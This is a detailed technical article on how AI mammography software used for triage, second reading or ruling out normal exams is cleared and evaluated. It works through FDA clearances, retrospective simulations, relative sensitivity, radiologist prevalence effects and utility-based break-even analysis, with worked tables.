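A triage tool changes the order in which radiologists read exams. If it fails to flag a tumour, the exam waits behind the flagged ones, and then a radiologist reads it as usual. The programme still finds all 20 cancers, though it finds the unflagged ones later.

The delay is usually short. On a worklist of 100 exams, the constructed device would flag about 40. Moving these to the front pushes each unflagged exam back by 20 places on average, or 20 minutes at one minute per exam. The delay could be much longer in a clinic with a permanent backlog, where newly flagged exams would keep moving ahead of older unflagged ones.

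The FDA created the triage category in February 2018 for ContaCT, software that alerts specialists to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, where minutes matter more than in mammography screening. The FDA (2020) later added the category to the regulations as section 892.2080. Under the eCFR definition, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". The device also may not mark a location on the image. The maker must test the software alone and show that it provides effective triage, for example through a shorter time to review. The section doesn't require evidence that radiologists read more accurately with the software, since it isn't supposed to affect how they read.

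For mammography, companies have reported how long their software takes, which differs from how much sooner a radiologist opens an exam with cancer. CureMetrix's cmTriage, which the FDA cleared in 2019, took 3.35 minutes on average, according to Innolitics. DeepHealth's triage tool Saige-Q took a median of 15.5 seconds for an ordinary digital mammogram and 197 seconds for tomosynthesis. In Innolitics' *Saige-Q*, DeepHealth also cites an FDA requirement for this product group, under which an AUC above 0.95 counts as effective triage. AUC is a sensible stand-in for time saved, because if the software ranks exams well and finishes before the radiologist starts, sorting by its result will bring most cancers forward.

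A recent example is CogNet AI-MT+, a tomosynthesis tool from the Texas company Medcognetics, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December. Medcognetics tested it on exams from 806 women, half of them with cancer. The AUC was 0.955, and the software flagged 88.1% of the cancers and left 91.6% of the other exams unflagged. The company had aimed for accuracy comparable to that of American radiologists, which it put at 86.9% sensitivity and 88.9% specificity. (In its conclusion, the company gives the sensitivity target as 89%, which the software didn't reach.) Under the clearance, a radiologist remains responsible for reviewing every exam.

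### Software inside a double-reading programme

In a double-reading programme, software can replace one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist still flags the 20 cancers, but the software has classified those exams as negative, so they go to arbitration or a consensus meeting as disagreements. The programme loses a cancer whenever the arbitrators accept the software's negative result. It also loses the three that only the second radiologist would have found. In return, the software flags the 73 cancers that the first radiologist missed among the high-scoring exams, though the second radiologist would have caught some of those.

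No programme would use the constructed device's threshold for a second reader, because about 40% of all exams would count as positive and most of them would go to arbitration. A practical threshold would be much higher, and the software would then miss far more than 35 cancers. A sensitivity that would be dangerous in a rule-out device may be acceptable in a second reader, because a radiologist reads the same exams.

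The programme acts on the pair's joint decision after arbitration, so a trial has to measure that decision. Researchers compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus the software on the number of cancers detected and the number of women recalled. Since the main aim is to save work, they usually test for noninferiority instead of improvement. They need both endpoints because software could maintain detection by sending more women for further tests.

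Software can also choose which exams get a second radiologist. Low-scoring exams are read once and the others twice. At least one radiologist still reads every exam, and the programme loses only the three extra cancers that the second radiologist would have found. The endpoints are the same as before, plus the number of readings saved.

In a double-reading programme, second readings are half of the initial readings, so dropping them can't save more than half. Yao and Chae describe a proposed Norwegian workflow in which AI reads every exam first and only high-risk exams go to a radiologist for a "second read". Compared with double reading, a cut of about 70% in human reading leaves about 600 readings per 1,000 exams instead of 2,000, so at least 400 or so exams get no human reading. For those women the software is a rule-out device, although the description makes it sound like a second reader.

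The same commentary covers a French study by Tourasse and colleagues, who tried AI as a second check on mammograms already classified as normal or benign. If the software is added to the existing readings, its misses leave women no worse off than they would be without it. The trade-off is between the extra cancers it finds and the extra recalls it causes.

### Rule-out devices

With a rule-out device, the 20 women receive a normal result, and no later step in the screening visit can correct it. The device makes no difference to the other 15 women with low-scoring cancers. Nor does it help the 73 women whose cancers the radiologist misses among the retained exams, unless the radiologist also sees its scores or marks. Its benefits are saved reading time and fewer false recalls, so on its own it cannot make up for the cancers it causes screening to miss.

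For this reason, the central endpoint is the number of cancers among the unread exams, and above all the number that a radiologist would have found. Total cancer detection can mask these losses. A radiologist reading every exam would find 612 of the 700 cancers. Missing 20 of those 612 would reduce detection by 3.3%, and a large trial with a 5% noninferiority margin could still show noninferiority. If the clinic also introduced a reading aid for the retained exams, and the aid helped find 20 of the 73, the total would not change, even though 20 women would have received a false all-clear that a radiologist would have prevented.

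A multi-reader study of a reading aid can't supply the missing number directly, because its readers see every exam, including those a rule-out device would remove. But its unaided readings can help, since they show how many of the radiologists found each cancer that the software scores low.

### Why a high AUC or a triage clearance is not enough

A rule-out device depends on the lowest scores, so two devices with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many cancers they miss. The next table compares the constructed device (A) with another invented one (B). Each ROC curve consists of straight lines through the two points given.

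| In 100,000 women, 700 with cancer | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 70% | 81% |
| Sensitivity at 60% specificity | 95% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cancers flagged as a triage tool, at 90% specificity | 490 | 567 |
| Cancers missed as a rule-out device, at 60% specificity | 35 | 70 |

Device B is the better triage tool because it gives high scores to more of the obvious cancers, but it is the worse rule-out device because it leaves more of the difficult cancers among the exams it rates as safest.

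An AUC above that of radiologists doesn't show that a device can safely rule out exams either. In a study that the French company Therapixel submitted to the FDA, its reading aid on its own had an AUC of 0.84 on tomosynthesis exams, compared with an average of 0.79 for 20 unaided radiologists, according to Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0*. The software ranked the exams better overall, but it could still have given its lowest scores to some cancers that most of the radiologists saw. Therapixel writes in its summary for version 5, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June, that the person reading the mammogram "remains the sole decision-maker".

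The AUC also depends on which exams go into the test. DeepHealth reported 0.985 for Saige-Q on tomosynthesis and, a year later, 0.930 for Saige-Dx without a reader. The products may differ, but the test sets did too. For Saige-Q, the company left out women whom radiologists had recalled and who turned out not to have cancer. Their exams are probably the hardest cancer-free exams to tell from cancer, and leaving them out makes almost any software look better. A rule-out device might spare these women a needless recall, which is one of the main benefits of rule-out, but the Saige-Q test did not measure it.

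This makes some published figures look too good. At a specificity of 89.9%, Saige-Q had a sensitivity of 95.7%. If both figures held in ordinary screening, the software could remove about 90% of exams and miss only 30 of the 700 cancers, a far better result than the constructed device's. But in the UCLA study, which used ordinary screening exams, Transpara had to retain 42% of exams to reach a similar sensitivity (94.0%). Better software may explain part of that gap, but some of it probably comes from the choice of cases.

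Clearance means that the FDA found a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison device for cmTriage was the stroke software ContaCT, and the one for Saige-Q was cmTriage. Each company therefore showed only that its product was as safe and effective as another triage tool, in a workflow where a radiologist reads every exam.

If a clinic ignored the terms of the clearance and stopped reading the exams that CogNet AI-MT+ leaves unflagged, the device would remove 91% of exams in the constructed cohort and miss 83 of the 700 cancers, with an NPV of 99.91%. These figures assume the accuracy Medcognetics reported. A tool that sorts radiologists' worklist can fairly aim to match their sensitivity, but one that removes exams needs a higher sensitivity, because radiologists would also miss some of the cancers among the exams they still read.

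In Medcognetics' own test, its software failed to flag about 48 of the 403 cancers. That number is enough to describe how often a cancer would have to wait if the software were used for triage. To evaluate it for rule-out, Medcognetics would also need to report how many of the 48 a radiologist would have recalled, which its test of the software alone did not measure.

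## What is lost and gained when the device and the radiologist are combined

Past screening exams already have a record of whether the radiologist recalled the woman. Researchers can use these records to check which cancers the radiologist caught but the device would have ruled out, and to count the false recalls that the device would have prevented.

### Replaying past exams with the device in place

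Researchers usually do this with a retrospective simulation:

1. Collect past exams with the radiologists' recall decisions, and establish which women had cancer.
2. Run the software on the images and choose a threshold.
3. Change the decision to "normal" for every exam below the threshold, whatever the radiologist decided.
4. Keep the recorded decision for every other exam, and compare the outcome with that of the radiologists alone.

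Step 4 assumes that radiologists would read the retained exams exactly as they did when the other exams were still in the queue. Fan and colleagues call this the assumption of consistent behaviour.

This assumption fixes the direction of the result before anyone runs the software. In the simulated workflow, the programme recalls a woman only if the device retains her exam and the radiologist recalled her. Everyone on the new recall list was therefore on the old one too. The device can strike names off the list but can't add any. In numbers:

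combined sensitivity = (cancers recalled − recalled cancers ruled out) / all women with cancer

combined specificity = (healthy women not recalled + false recalls ruled out) / all healthy women

The number subtracted in the first line and the number added in the second are both at least zero, so sensitivity must fall or stay the same, and specificity must rise or stay the same.

The proof holds for any device, even one that removes exams at random. In the constructed cohort, removing 60% of exams this way would raise specificity from 92.2% to 96.9% but lower sensitivity from 87.4% to 35%. A rise in specificity is therefore not evidence that the software can identify normal exams.

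Real devices show the same pattern, but less drastically. Fan and colleagues re-analysed a simulation by Yala and colleagues on 26,540 American exams. Ruling out 30% of exams lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 88.0% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.8%. Ruling out 70% lowered sensitivity to 75.9% and raised specificity to 97.3%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many false recalls must be avoided to justify one more missed cancer.

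### Absolute and relative sensitivity

A device's absolute sensitivity is the share of all cancers it retains, whether or not a radiologist found them. Its relative sensitivity is the share of radiologist-detected cancers it retains. Multiplying the radiologists' sensitivity by the relative sensitivity gives the sensitivity of the combined workflow.

Absolute and relative sensitivity can differ a lot. When Hovda and colleagues treated the lowest-scoring 70% of their million Norwegian exams as negative, that group contained 107 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. The absolute sensitivity was therefore 90.6% and the relative sensitivity 98.2%. Screening had already missed the 625 interval cancers, so only the 107 count as a loss. Both radiologists had given 12 of those 107 a suspicion score above 2 on the five-point scale, so the software's misses weren't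 all borderline cases.

Relative sensitivity depends on the radiologists as well as the software. When radiologists are better at finding subtle cancers, the device can rule out more cancers that they would have found, so the same device can have a lower relative sensitivity at a clinic with better radiologists.

### A simulation with almost no lost cancers

One team published its simulation twice, first as a preprint by Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022), and then as a journal article, *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (2024). The Californian company Whiterabbit.ai developed the software, helped fund the work and employed most of the team.

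They tested the software on 14,831 exams from three sources. Washington University in St. Louis supplied 11,592 exams, 101 of them with cancer. The other two sets, from the American screening company ONsite and a British research database, were small and had a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so they reweighted the results to resemble it. They had used separate exams to set one threshold to retain 99% of cancers and a higher one to retain 97%. The cancer counts given below for the 97% target are calculated from the published percentages.

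| | Washington University | ONsite | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold set for 99% sensitivity** | | | |
| Exams ruled out | 41.6% | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| False recalls avoided | 31.1% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| Benign biopsies avoided | 7.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Radiologist-detected cancers lost | 0 of 95 | 0 of 322 | 2 of 552 |
| **Threshold set for 97% sensitivity** | | | |
| Exams ruled out | 56.4% | 31.6% | 51.7% |
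| False recalls avoided | 43.5% | 22.7% | 29.6% |
| Benign biopsies avoided | 12.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Radiologist-detected cancers lost | 2 of 95 | 2 of 322 | 6 of 552 |

In every column, the device avoids a smaller share of false recalls than of readings, and an even smaller share of benign biopsies. This is probably because the software also tends to give higher scores to images that worry a radiologist. A programme can't assume that ruling out 40% of exams will prevent 40% of its false recalls.

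Double reading also leaves less room to improve specificity. At the lower threshold, specificity rose from 88.9% to 92.4% at Washington University, where one radiologist reads each exam. For the final decision in the British programme, it rose only from 97.1% to 97.6%, since double reading had already eliminated many false alarms.

The team concluded from a noninferiority test that the device did not affect cancer detection. The test's margin was a loss of 0.25 cancers per 1,000 exams. Radiologists at Washington University found 5.55 cancers per 1,000 exams, so the device could have lost 4.5% of those cancers and still counted as noninferior. Across the roughly 40 million mammograms performed in the United States each year, a loss of that size would be 10,000 cancers.

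The observed loss at Washington University was zero, but 95 cancers are too few to rule out a small loss, so "unaffected" is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for relative sensitivity runs from 96.2% to 100%, and its lower end corresponds to about 0.21 lost cancers per 1,000 exams, just inside the margin.

The workload saved also varied with the X-ray scanner. At Washington University, the device ruled out 54.0% of exams from an older scanner model and 34.9% from a newer one. At ONsite, the figures were 36.5% and 10.0%. Pedemonte and colleagues suspect the cause was the training data, which contained 4,867 exams with cancer from the older model and only 1,294 from the newer one.

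### Gross and net losses in 114,229 exams

A much larger simulation, in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found heavier losses. It used 114,229 screening exams performed at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2006 and 2023. Of these, 864 (0.76%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. The radiologists had recalled 716 of the women with cancer and missed 148, a sensitivity of 82.9%. They also recalled 9,176 women without cancer.

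The software was Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. It accepts only two-dimensional mammograms. For some of the women, the radiologists also had tomosynthesis images, which Mirai could not use.

Bernstein and colleagues define three rates, all divided by the number of ruled-out exams:

- The **gross false omission rate** is the ordinary false omission rate, which counts every cancer among the ruled-out exams.
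- The **net false omission rate** counts only the cancers that the radiologist had recalled.
- The **adjusted net false omission rate** starts from the net count and subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists would find among the retained exams because the device had thinned out their worklist.

The full cross-table gives the first two. It splits the exams by the software's decision, the radiologist's decision and the truth, and is shown here for two thresholds.

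| | Ruled out at 0.05 | Retained at 0.05 | Ruled out at 0.20 | Retained at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, radiologist recalled | 30 | 686 | 141 | 575 |
| Cancer, radiologist did not recall | 19 | 129 | 82 | 66 |
| No cancer, radiologist recalled | 2,444 | 6,732 | 5,803 | 3,373 |
| No cancer, radiologist did not recall | 38,634 | 65,555 | 79,194 | 24,995 |
| Total | 41,127 | 73,102 | 85,220 | 29,009 |

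At a threshold of 0.05, the device rules out 36% of exams, including 49 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 19 of those cancers but recalled the other 30, so the programme misses 30 more cancers with the device than without it. However, 2,444 women avoid a false recall. At 0.20, the device rules out 75% of exams, including 223 with cancer, 141 of which radiologists had recalled. The next table gives these counts as rates; the last three rows are calculated from the cross-table.

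| | Radiologists alone | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross false omission rate | – | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | – | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Relative sensitivity | – | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| Sensitivity of the whole workflow | 82.9% | 79.4% | 66.6% |
| Specificity of the whole workflow | 91.9% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

Like the NPV, the net rate understates the harm of the higher threshold. The rate slightly more than doubles between the two thresholds, while the number of lost cancers rises almost fivefold. The 44,093 exams added at 0.20 contain 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or 2.5 per 1,000, compared with 0.7 per 1,000 among the exams ruled out at the lower threshold.

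These losses can't be calculated from the separate accuracy of Mirai and the radiologists, because the two tended to miss the same cancers. If they had missed cancers independently, the device would have ruled out 41 recalled cancers at the lower threshold and 185 at the higher one. It actually ruled out 30 and 141.

Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.20 because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They call this threshold "mathematically optimal", but it is optimal only if a percentage point of sensitivity is worth the same as a percentage point of specificity. This cohort had 131 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so under J the harm of ruling out one cancer equals the benefit of ruling out 131 normal exams. It's hard to see why a screening programme would want to weigh them that way.

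Mirai also performs much worse in this role than some other systems. At a threshold of 0.17, it would rule out 70.5% of exams and lose 125 of the 716 recalled cancers, or 17%. The system that Hovda and colleagues tested lost 1.8% of screen-detected cancers at almost the same workload. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, another Norwegian simulation, found that leaving 70.8% of 99,489 exams unread would have lost 21 of 688 screen-detected cancers, or 3.1%. The populations and reading systems differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Bernstein and colleagues stress that they were demonstrating a method of calculation, not assessing Mirai or recommending a threshold.

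### Can better reading make up for the lost cancers?

The most encouraging result in the San Francisco study is the estimate of no additional missed cancers at a 36% cut in caseload. It comes from the adjusted rate. At the 0.05 threshold, radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the retained exams. Suppose that with a shorter worklist they would catch 30% of these. That adds about 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost, and the adjusted rate is

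(30 − 0.30 × 129) / 41,127 = −0.02%

which Bernstein and colleagues round to zero in their text. At the next threshold they tried, 0.06, the device loses 40 cancers and the same assumption recovers only 36.

Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% "for illustrative purposes only" and say that the true figure is unknown. They also calculated results for 10%, 50% and 70%. With 10%, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before. It is more useful to know how much radiologists would have to improve to break even, which is the number of lost cancers divided by the number that radiologists had missed among the retained exams.

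| Threshold | Exams ruled out | Recalled cancers lost | Cancers missed among retained exams | Share radiologists would have to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.07 | 46% | 46 | 112 | 41% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.12 | 61% | 93 | 91 | Impossible |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At thresholds of 0.12 and above, the programme would be worse off than before even if radiologists read the retained exams perfectly. At 0.05, the break-even point is 23%, but it could be from about 16% to 33% because of chance variation in the count of 30. To reach 23%, radiologists would have to raise their sensitivity on the retained exams from 84.2% to 87.9%.

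Bernstein and colleagues define the adjusted rate as a probability, but it subtracts cancers found among retained exams and then divides by the number of ruled-out exams. The result can be negative, so it can't be any woman's risk. It is a net result for the whole programme and, like total cancer detection, it can hide the fact that 30 women received a false all-clear.

### How radiologists might read what is left

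Bernstein and colleagues give three reasons why radiologists might find more cancers after a device has removed the easy exams. The radiologists would have fewer exams to read, and long workdays make them less accurate. Cancer would be more common among the exams they did read. And they would know, or sense, that the software had classified each of these exams as too suspicious to discard. The same changes could also lead them to recall more healthy women.

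The best-studied of these is the effect of prevalence. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested it in a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 exams with cancer and 50 without to the normal worklist of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 exams in one laboratory session, where half the exams showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could have been chance.

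A rule-out device changes prevalence far less than that. In San Francisco, 7.6 of every 1,000 exams showed cancer, and ruling out 36% of exams would raise this to 11.1 per 1,000 among the rest. The extra test cases in the Boston clinic roughly tripled its prevalence, from 0.3% to 1%, and Evans and colleagues thought even that change was too small to matter. Pedemonte and colleagues similarly expect that radiologists might not notice a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, although they think radiologists could become more attentive if they know the software has removed the easy exams.

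*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed it 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of trials, 16% when it appeared in 10% and 7% when it appeared in half. If misses fall steadily with each doubling of prevalence between 1% and 10%, raising prevalence from 7.6 to 11.1 cancers per 1,000 would eliminate about 8% of misses. That would recover about ten of the 129 missed cancers, a third of what the programme needs to break even. This estimate is rough because the task was not mammography, but it suggests that most of the 30% reduction in misses would have to come from less fatigue or from the radiologist knowing that the software had retained the exam.

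A Swedish study shows how far recall can rise at the same time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 old screening exams in pairs, without AI. Half the exams came from women with cancer, but nobody told the radiologists how many did. The new readers recalled 307 of the 379 women with cancer, compared with 232 for the original readers. But they also recalled 124 healthy women, up from 6, and specificity fell from 98% to 67%.

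No rule-out device would produce a worklist in which half of the exams show cancer. The new readers also lacked the women's earlier images, which may explain some of the false alarms. But a much smaller increase in false alarms would still matter. In San Francisco at the 0.05 threshold, radiologists had recalled 9.3% of the healthy women whose exams the device retained. If that share rose to 12.7%, the extra false recalls would offset the 2,444 that the device prevents.

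Fan and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect radiologists to adjust how readily they recall women in a way that increases the overall benefit, which would make the simulated result a lower bound. This holds only if radiologists adjust in the right direction and by the right amount. Recall has moved in both directions in programmes that introduced some form of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 20% fall in a Danish programme and a 13% rise in a Spanish one.

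Bernstein and colleagues propose replacing the assumed 30% with a figure measured in a multi-reader study, in which radiologists would read without the software and with it at several thresholds. They suggest that regulators could then set the threshold where the adjusted rate is zero. But at 11.1 cancers per 1,000 exams, each radiologist would have to read about 9,000 exams to see 100 cancers. Using a set enriched with cancers would make the study manageable, but it would measure how radiologists read when cancer is common, which led the Swedish readers to recall a third of the healthy women. Prospective trials avoid this problem because radiologists read the retained exams at the prevalence the device leaves.

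## Weighing lost cancers against avoided recalls

In the San Francisco simulation, ruling out 36% of exams would have missed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught and spared 2,444 women a false recall. A simulated device can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so these measures can't show whether that trade is a good one. Fan and colleagues propose either comparing the predictive values of the whole workflow with and without the device, or deciding how many avoided false recalls are worth one lost cancer.

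They tried both on the American simulation in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (Yala, Schuster and colleagues, 2019). At its published threshold, the model removed 19.3% of the 26,540 exams. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. The published percentages fit a test set with 191 cancers, of which radiologists had recalled 173. The device therefore lost one cancer and avoided about 184 false recalls.

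### Predictive values of the whole workflow

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a recalled woman has cancer. The NPV here covers every woman with a normal result, whether from the device or from a radiologist.

Both values have a simple geometry on the ROC graph, where the radiologists' performance is a single point. A straight line from the bottom left corner to that point has this slope:

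LR+ = sensitivity / false-positive rate

This is the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), the factor by which a recall multiplies the odds of cancer. The PPV equals LR+ / (LR+ + Q), where Q is the number of women without cancer for each woman with it. All points on the line therefore have the same PPV, and points to its left have a higher PPV. A second line runs from the radiologists' point to the top right corner, and its slope is the negative likelihood ratio (LR−). All points on this line have the same NPV, and points above it have a higher NPV.

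A workflow to the left of the first line and above the second has higher positive and negative predictive values than the radiologists. This region includes every point with better sensitivity and specificity, plus a wedge on each side where one of the two is slightly worse. Because the region is larger, Fan and colleagues consider predictive values statistically more powerful than sensitivity and specificity. If both ROC curves flatten steadily as they rise, a workflow in this region also lies on a higher curve than the radiologists, so a change of threshold alone can't produce the improvement.

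A rule-out device moves the point down and to the left, so it has to land in the lower wedge. In the Yala data, LR+ rises from 13.9 to 15.5, and the PPV from 9.2% to 10.1%. But the LR− also rises, from 0.094 / 0.935 = 0.101 to 0.099 / 0.942 = 0.105, so the NPV falls slightly, from 99.927% to 99.924%.

The counts show how hard it is to avoid this. The device moves some women from the recalled group to the group with normal results. The PPV rises if cancer is rarer among these women than among all recalled women, which here means at least ten avoided false recalls for each lost cancer. (Fan and colleagues write that the PPV must rise if the device does better than guessing. Strictly, it has to do better than guessing among the women whom radiologists recall.)

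The NPV rises only if cancer is rarer among the moved women, whose exams had all looked suspicious to radiologists, than among the women radiologists had already judged normal. That requires about 1,370 avoided false recalls per lost cancer. Radiologists made only about 1,710 false recalls in the whole test set, so even a device that prevented all of them could lose only one cancer and still raise the NPV.

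For any ratio between ten and 1,370, the PPV improves but the NPV worsens. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes predictive values ambiguous for this device too.

They also calculated how often the device would win on both values by chance, using 5,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data with replacement). The device won in 36% of samples at a rule-out rate of 10%, where it had lost one cancer, in 13% at a rate of 20%, where it had lost two, and in 0.6% at a rate of 30%, where it had lost five. A sample leaves out any given exam about 37% of the time, two given exams about 14% and five about 0.7%. The device therefore wins almost only when a sample leaves out every cancer it lost.

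### Expected utility and the break-even rule

The second method starts by giving each of the four screening outcomes a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of a workflow is the average over everyone screened:

U = U(TP) × P(TP) + U(FN) × P(FN) + U(TN) × P(TN) + U(FP) × P(FP)

Here TP, FN, TN and FP are true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives, and P is the share of women with each outcome. With prevalence p, P(TP) is p × sensitivity and P(FP) is (1 − p) × the false-positive rate. Substituting these, and the matching terms for the other two outcomes, gives:

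U = constant + p × sensitivity × [U(TP) − U(FN)] − (1 − p) × false-positive rate × [U(TN) − U(FP)]

The first bracket is the benefit of detecting a cancer instead of missing it. The second is the benefit of giving a healthy woman a normal result instead of a false recall. Their ratio is the relative utility:

relative utility = [U(TP) − U(FN)] / [U(TN) − U(FP)]

Two workflows have the same expected utility if the gain in one term exactly offsets the loss in the other. On the ROC graph, such workflows lie on a straight line with slope Q / relative utility, and any point above the line is better. Nobody has to assign a utility to each of the four outcomes, because those utilities affect the comparison only through the relative utility.

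In counts, the equal-utility line becomes a break-even rule. A device that loses cancers increases expected utility only if

false recalls avoided / cancers lost > relative utility

An earlier conference version, *Use of equivalent relative utility to evaluate artificial intelligence-based rule-out devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), used this break-even value directly.

The rule correctly handles cancers that both the radiologist and the device miss. They count equally against the workflows with and without the device, so they cancel out. Bernstein and colleagues criticise Fan and colleagues' approach for ignoring these cancers. That is a fair objection to a device's own NPV, but not to a comparison of the two workflows' expected utility.

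### How radiologists' behaviour yields a figure of 162

Fan and colleagues use a relative utility of 162 for the United States. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) inferred this value from radiologists' decisions in a large American trial of digital mammography, without asking anyone how they value the outcomes.

A radiologist who recalled slightly more women would find a few more cancers and cause more false recalls. If radiologists already strike the best balance, the benefit of finding those cancers equals the harm of the added false recalls, and the slope of their ROC curve at that point equals Q / relative utility. Abbey and colleagues estimated the slope from the radiologists' suspicion scores. Cancer prevalence in the trial was 0.59%, so Q was about 168, and a slope close to 1 gives a relative utility close to 168.

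Their preferred estimate was 162, give or take 14%. Other choices of rating scale, follow-up time and curve-fitting method gave values from 66 to 227. They describe 162 as broadly consistent with earlier estimates made with other methods.

If one detected cancer is worth 162 avoided false recalls, a recall is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 163, or 0.61%. The average woman in the Yala test set had a 0.72% chance before anyone looked at her images, so by this standard, recalling every woman would be better than recalling none. This suggests that 162 may be too high, or at least that it doesn't capture the full burden of a recall.

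Cost is another rough check. Pedemonte and colleagues cite an estimate that false positives cost the American health system about $2.8 billion a year, across more than 38 million exams. At the national benchmark of 78 false recalls per 1,000 exams, each false recall costs a little under $1,000, so 162 cost about $150,000, not counting the women's anxiety and time.

A relative utility of 162 is also close to the weighting in Youden's J, as Abbey and colleagues note. However, it doesn't support the threshold of 0.20 that Bernstein and colleagues derived from J, because they applied J to the software alone and so counted each normal exam removed from reading as a benefit. Abbey and colleagues weighed false recalls, which are much rarer and matter much more to the woman. In the combined workflow, the 0.20 threshold lowers J from 0.75 to 0.64.

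### The American simulation at each rule-out rate

To compare workflows, Fan and colleagues calculate where each equal-utility line meets the vertical axis of the ROC graph:

intercept = sensitivity − (Q / relative utility) × false-positive rate

The score would be 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for a programme that recalled nobody. It is equivalent to subtracting one cancer from the number found for every 162 false recalls, then dividing by the total number of cancers. The radiologists found 173 of the 191 cancers and made about 1,710 false recalls. Subtracting 10.6 cancers for the false recalls leaves 162.4, and dividing by 191 gives a score of 0.850.

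The counts in the next table are calculated from the published percentages, so rounding could shift each count of avoided false recalls by up to 26.

| Exams ruled out | False recalls avoided | Cancers lost | Avoided per cancer lost | Intercept (95% interval) | Probability that utility rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.850 (0.806–0.890) | – |
| 10% | 105 | 1 | 105 | 0.849 (0.803–0.890) | 36.5% |
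| 19.3% (published threshold) | 184 | 1 | 184 | 0.851 (0.806–0.895) | 72.1% |
| 20% | 211 | 2 | 105 | 0.847 (0.801–0.888) | 40.9% |
| 30% | 343 | 5 | 69 | 0.835 (0.787–0.882) | 12.5% |
| 40% | 501 | 9 | 56 | 0.819 (0.768–0.865) | 1.6% |
| 50% | 659 | 15 | 44 | 0.793 (0.737–0.845) | 0% |
| 60% | 817 | 23 | 36 | 0.756 (0.696–0.813) | 0% |
| 70% | 1,001 | 28 | 36 | 0.736 (0.676–0.796) | 0% |
| 80% | 1,186 | 51 | 23 | 0.622 (0.553–0.690) | 0% |
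| 90% | 1,396 | 70 | 20 | 0.529 (0.460–0.599) | 0% |

The device slightly increases expected utility at the published threshold but reduces it at every other threshold, all of which come from the appendix to the Yala study. One cancer accounts for the difference between the two sources. When the rule-out rate rises from 19.3% to 20%, the device loses a second cancer, and the ratio of avoided recalls to lost cancers drops from 184 to 105. The favourable result is itself uncertain, because rounding alone allows any ratio from 158 to 211.

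Fan and colleagues conclude that no threshold produces a statistically significant improvement, and that losses are small up to a rule-out rate of about 30%. (They put the loss at that rate at 5%, but the intercepts in their table give just under 2%.)

The wide intervals make the evidence against high rule-out rates look weaker than it is. At a 50% rule-out rate, the intervals with and without the device overlap, but the workflow with the device did not do better in any of the bootstrap samples. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of cancers radiologists find, which affects both workflows alike. The last column is a better guide because it compares the two workflows within each sample.

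### A version that needs only recall and detection rates

Sensitivity and specificity require knowing which of the women with normal results had cancer. Many programmes know only how many women they recalled and how many cancers they found among them. The formula can be rearranged to use just those figures:

score = detection rate − recall rate / (1 + relative utility)

Fan and colleagues applied this version to a simulation by Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. The simulation used 122,969 exams from central Norway, each read by two radiologists between 2009 and 2018. Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. In three of the 11 scenarios, no radiologist reads the exams with the lowest scores, and two radiologists read the rest as usual.

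European programmes recall fewer women than American ones, so Fan and colleagues replaced the American relative utility with one derived from a 2005 Dutch study. In that study, Otten and colleagues estimated how many cancers radiologists would find at different recall rates. At Norway's recall rate of 3.2%, the slope of the curve relating cancers found to recalls implied one extra cancer for every 112 extra recalls. The other 111 are false recalls, so the relative utility is 111.

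| Exams left unread | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers | False recalls avoided per cancer lost | Score per 1,000 exams (95% interval) | Probability that utility rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,896 | 752 | – | 5.83 (5.40–6.27) | – |
| 50% | 3,201 | 735 | 40 | 5.74 (5.31–6.17) | 0.18% |
| 70% | 2,564 | 719 | 39 | 5.66 (5.24–6.08) | 0% |
| 90% | 1,437 | 653 | 24 | 5.21 (4.81–5.60) | 0% |

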